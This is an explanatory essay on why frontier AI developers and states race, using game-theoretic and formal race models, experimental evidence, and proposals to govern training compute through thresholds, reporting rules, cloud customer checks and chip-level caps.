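# Making AI development stable instead of a race: compute limits, incentives and agreements

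## Why rival developers race, and what would make restraint hold

An AI race is a competition in which each AI developer gives up safety or caution because it expects its rivals to advance. The competitors are frontier developers, the companies or state programmes that build the most capable AI models of their time, including the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They depend on compute, the chips and processing that train and run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. In 2026 much of the alarm was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was starting to happen across the industry and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

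Most proposals for restraint are for either pacing or a pause. Pacing slows the growth of AI capability without halting development. A pause halts the development of more capable models while other work, such as safety research, continues. Amodei wants pacing and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a stop infeasible and undesirable. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Under either pacing or a pause, whoever slows down alone may fall behind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

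Self-stabilising arrangements are of interest because a party that abandons restraint sets off responses that make doing so unprofitable, which leads the parties back to restraint. In a race, by contrast, one party's departure from restraint gives the others a reason to copy it.

### What each party fears losing

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit it, according to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations (*Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). When Martin wrote, in September 2026, both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks had just fallen after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. But investors do not always punish restraint. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a short waiting period before it uses new models to improve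 later ones, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). This is weak evidence, since it covers only one morning's trading and the waiting period was a mild restraint.

The US government says it fears losing to China. Its July 2025 action plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" and promised to remove regulatory barriers (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). By June 2026 the administration had become more cautious, and an executive order set up voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. But in September President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026).

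China's government requires developers to register and test models under what Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations. But it described American calls for pacing as a "Cold War tactic", in the words of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Beijing may fear that an agreement would keep it in second place. Amodei's plan does little to ease such a fear, since it proposes talks with China while continuing to limit the chips China can buy.

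A military worry shared by the two governments underlies all this. According to an essay in Lawfare, winning may bring unassailable dominance, and coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how such a fear can override caution. In it, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. So it builds the system, although it accepts that the project might kill everyone.

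### How insecurity feeds acceleration

That decision then alarms the other side. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes two loops that both start from insecurity. In the first, an insecure state adopts industrial policy, which attracts investment and raises its AI capability. This makes its rival insecure, and the rival responds in the same way. In the second, insecure states refuse binding commitments, so their agreements are weak, and because nobody trusts these agreements, the states remain insecure. The two loops reinforce each other, because each failed agreement gives states another reason to build up their AI capability.

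Reddy finds only one force that counters the race. Visible harm leads the public to demand oversight, which slows developers down. This response comes late because harms take time to surface, and it weakens as the industry grows because lobbying grows with investment. Reddy's account is a diagram without measured quantities, so it doesn't show how strong each feedback loop is. It does show that an intervention could target the delay before harm becomes visible or the monitoring that lets governments respond.

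### The game in which both race

Game theory can model the first loop as a game between two developers, A and B. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or show restraint. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5 for racing alone (the temptation), R = 3 when both hold back (the reward), P = 1 when both race (the punishment) and S = 0 for holding back alone (the sucker's payoff). A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever T > R > P > S.

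Whether two countries are really in this position depends on what they believe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, let two equal countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives A, the other receives B, and if either has accelerated, both bear a shared cost c, which stands for catastrophe. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Acceleration is then the better choice whatever the rival does if

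(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the gain from jumping ahead of a cautious rival. If x is 0.2 and first place is worth 10 more than second, the gain is 3, and the countries race unless they estimate the shared cost c at more than 3. The model assumes that the full cost is incurred as soon as one country accelerates, so a second country that joins in adds no further danger. Because of this assumption, a country always wants to accelerate once it believes its rival will.

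### The game in which both might hold back

If the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 2 and the rest of the table stays the same, A prefers to hold back if B holds back, 3 against 2, but still prefers to race if B races. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first. They may still race if they doubt each other's restraint. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so A holds back only when q is at least one half.

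Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind, because it threatens war, loss of control and the end of democratic government even in the country that wins. Their payoffs are more lopsided, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for holding back alone. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the meaning clear. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it believes there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

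The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how much danger it takes to switch from one game to the other. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the loss if it does not, and p the chance of that loss. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. The expected payoff from racing alone is (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below zero once p exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10%, and at ninety-nine times as bad, it is 1%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race game could create conditions for cooperation.

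The algebra is right, but it settles less than the essay's title suggests. D and W are personal valuations, and as one commenter on the essay observed, a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing may value a quick win very highly. Both sides also have to be above the line, and each has to know that the other is. Their positions may also differ. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which, under some conditions, the leading state prefers to pause while the trailing state sees a chance to overtake and takes it.

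### The case for competition

Some people dispute the payoffs more fundamentally, because they think mutual restraint is worth less than a race. When the payoff from both sides racing (P) is greater than the payoff from mutual restraint (R), game theorists call the situation a deadlock. Both sides race because they prefer to, and neither would gain from agreeing to stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* itself reaches this result when catastrophe is very unlikely and the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

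There are serious reasons to hold this view. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and tells of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, more people will die for every year of delay. Capable AI may also be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei says that recruits who chose Anthropic for some safety practice told its rivals so, and that the rivals then became much more interested in that practice. He has an interest in crediting Anthropic with this influence, but employers often copy what helps their rivals recruit.

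The geopolitical version is that slowing down is the greater danger because others will not slow down. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argued that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call for prohibition. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, and it fits the table above, where S is the worst payoff. It is weaker against a slowdown that both sides can check. The Carnegie Endowment says that China's own rules did not dramatically slow its innovation, though registration and testing are much lighter burdens than a limit on capability.

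Much of the disagreement is about what the extra time would achieve. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who doubts that safety researchers would use the time well has good reason to put R lower.

### When the game repeats

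Even if the prisoner's dilemma is the right description, restraint can hold if the same parties meet repeatedly. Suppose each developer chooses anew every period whether to race, and gives the next period's payoff a weight d, between 0 and 1. Both follow the grim trigger rule, which means each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, then races forever. Each detects cheating only after k periods.

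Keeping the agreement pays R in every period, a total of R/(1 − d). Cheating pays T for k periods and P from then on, a total of [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, or, rearranged,

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If d is 0.9, d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, so the agreement holds if cheating goes undetected for six periods but fails if it goes undetected for seven.

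S, the payoff to the honest party while the other cheats, does not appear in the result because it plays no part in deterring cheating. It still strongly affects whether anyone would sign an agreement.

The weight d is better read as combining patience with the chance that the contest is still open next period. If a period is a month, a d of 0.9 compounds to 0.28 a year, which is far steeper than any normal discounting. Abraham and colleagues stress that AGI is a one-time event that ends the game. If the parties knew which round was the last, both would race in it, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the agreement would unravel to the beginning. An unknown end leaves room for restraint, but less of it as the end comes closer. If the chance that the contest ends in a given period rises from 10% to 30%, d falls from 0.9 to 0.7 even for perfectly patient parties,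 and the tolerable delay shrinks from six periods to one. Even this estimate is optimistic, since a party that cheats is also more likely to finish first. Recursive self-improvement makes restraint harder still if it brings the finish nearer.

### What can change the result

The condition shows which factors could be changed to help restraint hold. The table gives the longest delay in detection at which restraint still holds when one of these factors changes and the others stay the same.

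| Change | Periods of undetected cheating |
|---|---|
| None (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9) | 6 |
| A cheat, once caught, gets 0 instead of 1 | 8 |
| Racing alone pays 4 instead of 5 | 10 |
| Mutual restraint pays 4 instead of 3 | 13 |

The parties first need to agree on a quantity that separates racing from restraint. Compute is the usual candidate because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Inspections, embedded evaluators and reporting devices in chips shorten k, the delay before cheating is detected. Responses to cheating lower what the cheat receives after discovery. Taxes, liability and shared profits directly change T, the payoff from cheating, and R, the payoff from mutual restraint, and they have the largest effect in this example. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, but the direction of each effect does not.

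Who applies these levers matters as much as their size. The US government can fine either of two American companies, which lowers T from outside the game. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. No higher authority can compel Washington and Beijing to keep an agreement, so each must prefer to keep it. In an assurance game, checking is nearly enough, because neither side wants to race once it can see that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think states will have to rely on checking, since no realistic pledge could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties also need a credible punishment, which still depends on checking because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, a country cannot punish cheating that it has no means of detecting.

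A self-enforcing agreement need not be self-stabilising. The grim trigger is self-enforcing, but a single discovered cheat or false alarm leaves both sides racing for ever. For the parties to return to restraint, the punishment has to end, and how soon it can end depends on how quickly cheating is detected. With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, a cheat caught after one period gains nothing if two periods of renewed racing follow. After three periods of undetected cheating the punishment has to last five periods, and after six it has to last twenty-one. The punisher also loses, since it gets 1 a period from racing instead of 3 from restraint. A threat to race for two periods is therefore easy to believe, but a cheat threatened with twenty-one may bet that the other side will give up early.

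## What formal models of AI races predict

In the previous section's games, a developer either races or holds back, but real developers choose how much care to take, including how long to test a model and how many staff to put on safety work. Several formal models therefore treat safety as a quantity that a team can trade for speed, and calculate how much of it teams keep in a race.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

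*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ. Each then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

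µ determines how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by being more reckless. If µ is 10, skill nearly always decides the winner.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example.

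Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

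s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the solution is s = c/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they can win without neglecting safety.

If every team's capability is public, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. It would get at most s − Δ by doing so, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It therefore won't try to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses the smaller of Δ/e and 1.

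In an example with e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, they choose 0.4 and 0.3, the stronger team still wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses 0.2 to stay ahead even if its rival drops every precaution, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the chances of disaster in the same three cases are 50%, 55% and 20%. The last figure is low because a leader that can see it is far ahead can take more precautions and still win.

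Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging over all possible capabilities. When µ is no larger than e, this risk is 1 − µ/(en) with no information, 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] with private information and 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] with public information. The values in the table come from these formulas and the corresponding ones for larger µ.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities public |
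|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot (high µ), because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

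It is never worse for teams to know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than to know some or all of them, so Armstrong and colleagues call knowledge of capabilities an information hazard. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of total ignorance, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now know their rivals' released models well and their unreleased ones poorly, so they are somewhere between the private and public cases.

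### Luck, and what rivals should know about each other

The best score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, each equal to capability minus safety as before, and state 1 wins with probability

1/(1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A team with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the team with the higher score is certain to win, and the model becomes the two-team case of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

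Decisiveness (m) changes how much a state gains by cutting corners. When two states with full enmity are equally capable and both know it, the model predicts that each takes a share s = 2/m of the possible precautions, up to a maximum of 1. They take every precaution if m is 2 or less, half of them at m = 4 and a tenth at m = 20. When the state with the best score always wins, they take none.

The two models disagree about transparency. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, public information is never safer than private information under full enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether it is safer depends on m. In their model, openness has two effects. A state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In a highly decisive race, the second effect can outweigh the first. When luck matters more, a small cut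 in safety gives little advantage, and openness lowers the overall risk.

In their main illustration, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. This threshold is specific to those two values. With the same values and no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% risk with or without public information, so the harm from openness does not keep growing with m.

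Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated Soviet capability when the two rivals were close, and the United States put its delayed satellite programme back at the top of its priorities. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the United States sped up both times when it thought it was behind, and the model's explanation depends on how large one judges each gap to have been.

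According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, m is low in early, exploratory research and high once the participants in a race know which steps lead to success. If developers are now confident that more compute and more automated research will produce better models, publishing exactly how close they are could be harmful. This doesn't count against inspection, because both models define information as knowledge of a rival's capability, and neither lets a team make its restraint conditional on seeing the other's. In the repeated game of the previous section, faster detection of cheating made restraint easier to sustain. An agreement could let inspectors confirm that a company respects a limit on compute without revealing how good its models are.

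### When rewards and penalties backfire

Evolutionary models assume that players in a population try out strategies and tend to copy players with higher payoffs, rather than calculating the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a race of many rounds between pairs of developers. A safe developer gives up some payoff each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at speed v > 1, but faces a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. The first to finish wins a large prize.

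In a short race the prize dwarfs the income from each round, which leaves only speed and setbacks to consider. If both developers are unsafe, they finish v times as fast and keep the prize with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being safe when (1 − p)v is below 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v.

But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p > 1 − 1/(3v). The factor of 3 appears because an unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe player wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. With v = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players become safe without any rules. Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from safety, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. Below 33%, they also develop unsafely, but are better off than if they had all been safe.

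Copying the rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, does not help here because an unsafe player gains its lead in the first round and keeps it. Catching unsafe players and taking away that round's income does not help either, because the income is trivial next to the prize, so an effective penalty has to affect speed or the prize itself.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines penalties on speed. Safe players can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, but doing so also slows them somewhat. This reduces unsafe development in the middle zone even when the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. But penalties that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little cause what Han and colleagues call over-regulation, because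 they also suppress unsafe development below 33%, where the players gain from it.

Rewards avoid that problem but work less often. Suppose a safe player can give up h of its own speed to add g to another safe player's speed. The upper boundary becomes 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3v), so the reward helps only if g is greater than h. With v = 1.5, g = 1 and h = 0.5, the boundary falls from 78% to 67%. Players who give rewards also earn less than safe players who only receive them, so they never become common. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, and penalties when it is known to be high.

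Under a third option, voluntary commitments, the regulator doesn't need to know p. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of players who can commit to safety before they start. The partner or an outside institution punishes anyone who commits and then cheats, but players who decline to commit can develop unsafely without penalty. Players who commit develop unsafely if their partner has not committed. In the simulations, players who decline dominate when the risk is low, and players who keep their commitments and punish cheats take over in the lower part of the middle zone. When the partner has to do the punishing and loses a lot of speed by doing so, some players commit and cheat.

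In these models, over-regulation means regulation that lowers the racers' average payoff. The basic version puts the setback on the unsafe racer alone. Han and colleagues report the same results when the racers share the damage, but neither version counts the effects on people outside the race. With v = 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster is worth taking by this measure. That may be reasonable for a product whose failure would ruin only its maker, but the maximum acceptable risk would have to be far lower for an AI that could kill bystanders, unless they also gained enormously from the extra speed. Likewise, letting racers decline a safety commitment is harmless only if any damage falls on the racers alone.

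### What people do in such races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of this race with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader at the end won 100 units, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round. A winner who had always chosen unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The chance was half as high for a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time.

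Neither preregistered prediction was confirmed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. (One caption states the opposite, but the test statistics and the rest of the paper support this result.) Players often chose unsafe development even at 90%, where the only stable strategy in the accompanying model is to start safe and then copy the opponent.

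The other findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. In one, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had just made one. This fits the idea that corner-cutting spreads between rivals, but the result isn't firm. In a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated link is less than half as strong as in the comparable main analysis and just misses statistical significance.

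The evidence for the title's finding about falling behind is weaker still. In one of the detailed analyses, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but only if both players had just played safe, and the result barely reached significance. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often. The experiment shows that people will run large private risks to win a short race for small stakes, but because only the risk-taker could lose, it can't show how a company would act if its mistake could harm everyone.

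Role-play adds governments and a wider range of choices, but with less experimental control. Intelligence Rising is a game with cards and dice in which players act as government leaders and company executives while AI advances. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. A race between companies generally developed, and the companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). None of the formal models above includes this kind of deception. The evidence is the judgement of people who ran the games, without a comparison group, and the game was designed to be about AI competition. Such evidence is more useful for finding behaviour that the models leave out than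 for estimating how often it would happen.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Most of these results depend on the assumption of a single winner. In Han and colleagues' model, safe players take over in long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. This happens even at p = 60%, where unsafe players dominate short races. So a developer that expects a lasting business in a shared market has less reason to neglect safety than one that expects whoever builds superintelligence first to take the whole prize.

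The loser of a race may also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by giving the winner's precautions a weight of γ in overall safety and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. If nobody knows any capabilities and enmity is 1, each state's chosen safety is multiplied by γ. With equal weights, a state that would have chosen 0.6 chooses 0.3, because half the benefit of its care now goes to a rival it would hate to see win. Counting both sides' precautions suits AI better than the original assumption that only the winner's matter, since several companies test and deploy powerful models at the same time. It also makes a long lead less reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a larger gap between leader and laggard raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

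The players in these models also know how much danger each cut in safety adds. Real developers disagree about this, and one that underestimates the danger will cut more than the models predict. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, the more worried state chooses less safety against a less worried rival than it would against an equally worried one. Standard investment theory predicts that investors wait when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating. Tan tries to explain this in *The Suicide Region* with a game in which each side fears being pre-empted.

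Armstrong and colleagues treat the number of teams as fixed and suggest encouraging mergers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. But adding a cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this possibility by giving every team the same motives.

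None of the race models above lets knowledge leak from the leader to the others. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that it does. In his illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If anything like that is true, a leader that slows down also slows its follower, so it loses less of its lead than Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule implies. The leader can also bargain with its knowledge. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a self-enforcing pact in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

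## Using computing power as the thing to regulate

Proposed agreements between rivals usually limit compute, although an AI model also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for choosing compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 contributors, five of them then at OpenAI, disagreed about which policies, if any, would be desirable, so they wrote mostly about what is feasible.

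### Why chips are easier to control than code, data or talent

People can copy code, data and trained models at almost no cost, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. But two users can't use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Talent is also hard to govern, because nobody has a good measure of a researcher's ability and because civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do about where people work and what they think about.

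Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. In 2023, the world had only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class that companies used to train models like GPT-4. Once inspectors find the chips, they can count them and look up their speed.

Regulating compute is useful only if compute substantially affects what a model can do. Performance on the training task does improve smoothly as compute grows, and developers have spent more on it as a result. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months for 13 years, while the computing power a dollar buys took at least two years to double. Most of the growth therefore came from buying more chips, and outsiders can see those purchases.

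Sastry and colleagues also describe the weaknesses of regulating compute. A state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture does not show whether a data centre is training an AI. Compute is also only a rough guide to danger, since a specialised model for biology or warfare may need very little of it.

### From lithography machine to data centre

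Regulators can act at several stages in the supply of computing power. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Outside China, a few cloud companies own most of the data centres that can train large models, and they rent out much of the capacity.

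| Stage | Main firms | What a rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | License sales and record where each machine goes |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | Count or limit output |
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia | Register each chip and its buyer, or require built-in limits |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Require owners to report location and capacity, and admit inspectors |
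| Cloud rental | The same three | Require checks on customers and reports of large jobs |
| Training | Frontier developers | Require notice of runs above a compute threshold, or ban them |

Rules near the top of the table involve very few firms, but they apply equally to a chip that will train a frontier model and one that will forecast the weather, and they don't affect chips already in use. Rules near the bottom apply to the activity that causes concern, but they depend on many more people complying.

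In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold, especially smuggled ones, which leave few records. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but even a small untracked share could eventually be enough for a large training run. Chip production is also concentrated, though that may not last. Export controls already use this supply chain to keep advanced chips from China, but some critics fear that the controls speed up China's efforts to build its own, although those efforts began earlier.

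### How big a training run is, and what the law says about it

The usual estimate of the compute for a training run is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many now do, N counts only those.

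A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, this takes 25 million chip-hours, or 52 days on 20,000 chips.

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, at 10^25 operations. The example uses 3.6 times that amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of 10^26. The example uses 36% of that, so neither law would cover it. In both states, the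 heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These laws use thresholds to determine which developers must give the public information or take care to protect it. None of them stops anyone from training a larger model, so a pause would need a threshold that developers may not cross.

### Reports, customer checks and hard caps

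The United States briefly had a reporting rule of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which partly answers the objection that small specialised models can be dangerous. Owners also had to report the location and size of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed.

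The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run such a reporting system, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to cheat. It was an easy trial, since no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations by February 2024. The European system also relies on developers' self-reported figures.

Customer checks would give regulators another source of information. Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies can verify who is renting large amounts of compute, who owns the business and what the chips are for, as banks do with their customers under "know your customer" rules. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing. Under a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, which Ansari describes, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning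 when the total reached set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

With the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. If the first warning comes at 10% of that, a customer who spreads the work evenly over twelve providers never triggers one. Regulators would notice only if they combined the providers' records, including those of providers abroad. And if a company trains on its own chips, as Google and Meta can, no cloud provider is there to check on it. Customer checks are therefore better at finding unknown developers than at restraining the best-known ones.

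In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a hard cap on compute, which they call a Compute Pause Button. The team includes a member of the campaign group PauseAI. They prefer limiting compute to limiting dangerous abilities because tests can't detect failures that nobody has thought of, and because a compute limit takes effect before the model exists.

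The pause button would combine several controls. Export rules and production quotas would determine who may buy chips and how many are made, while a global registry would track each chip from factory to user. The chips would stop once a run reached the limit, or would need a licence to keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this system to income tax, where employers withhold most of the money in advance and auditors look for evasion later. They acknowledge that the changes to chips are not ready. Ansari cites estimates that chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A pause in the next few years would therefore have to rely on registries, inspectors and legal penalties.

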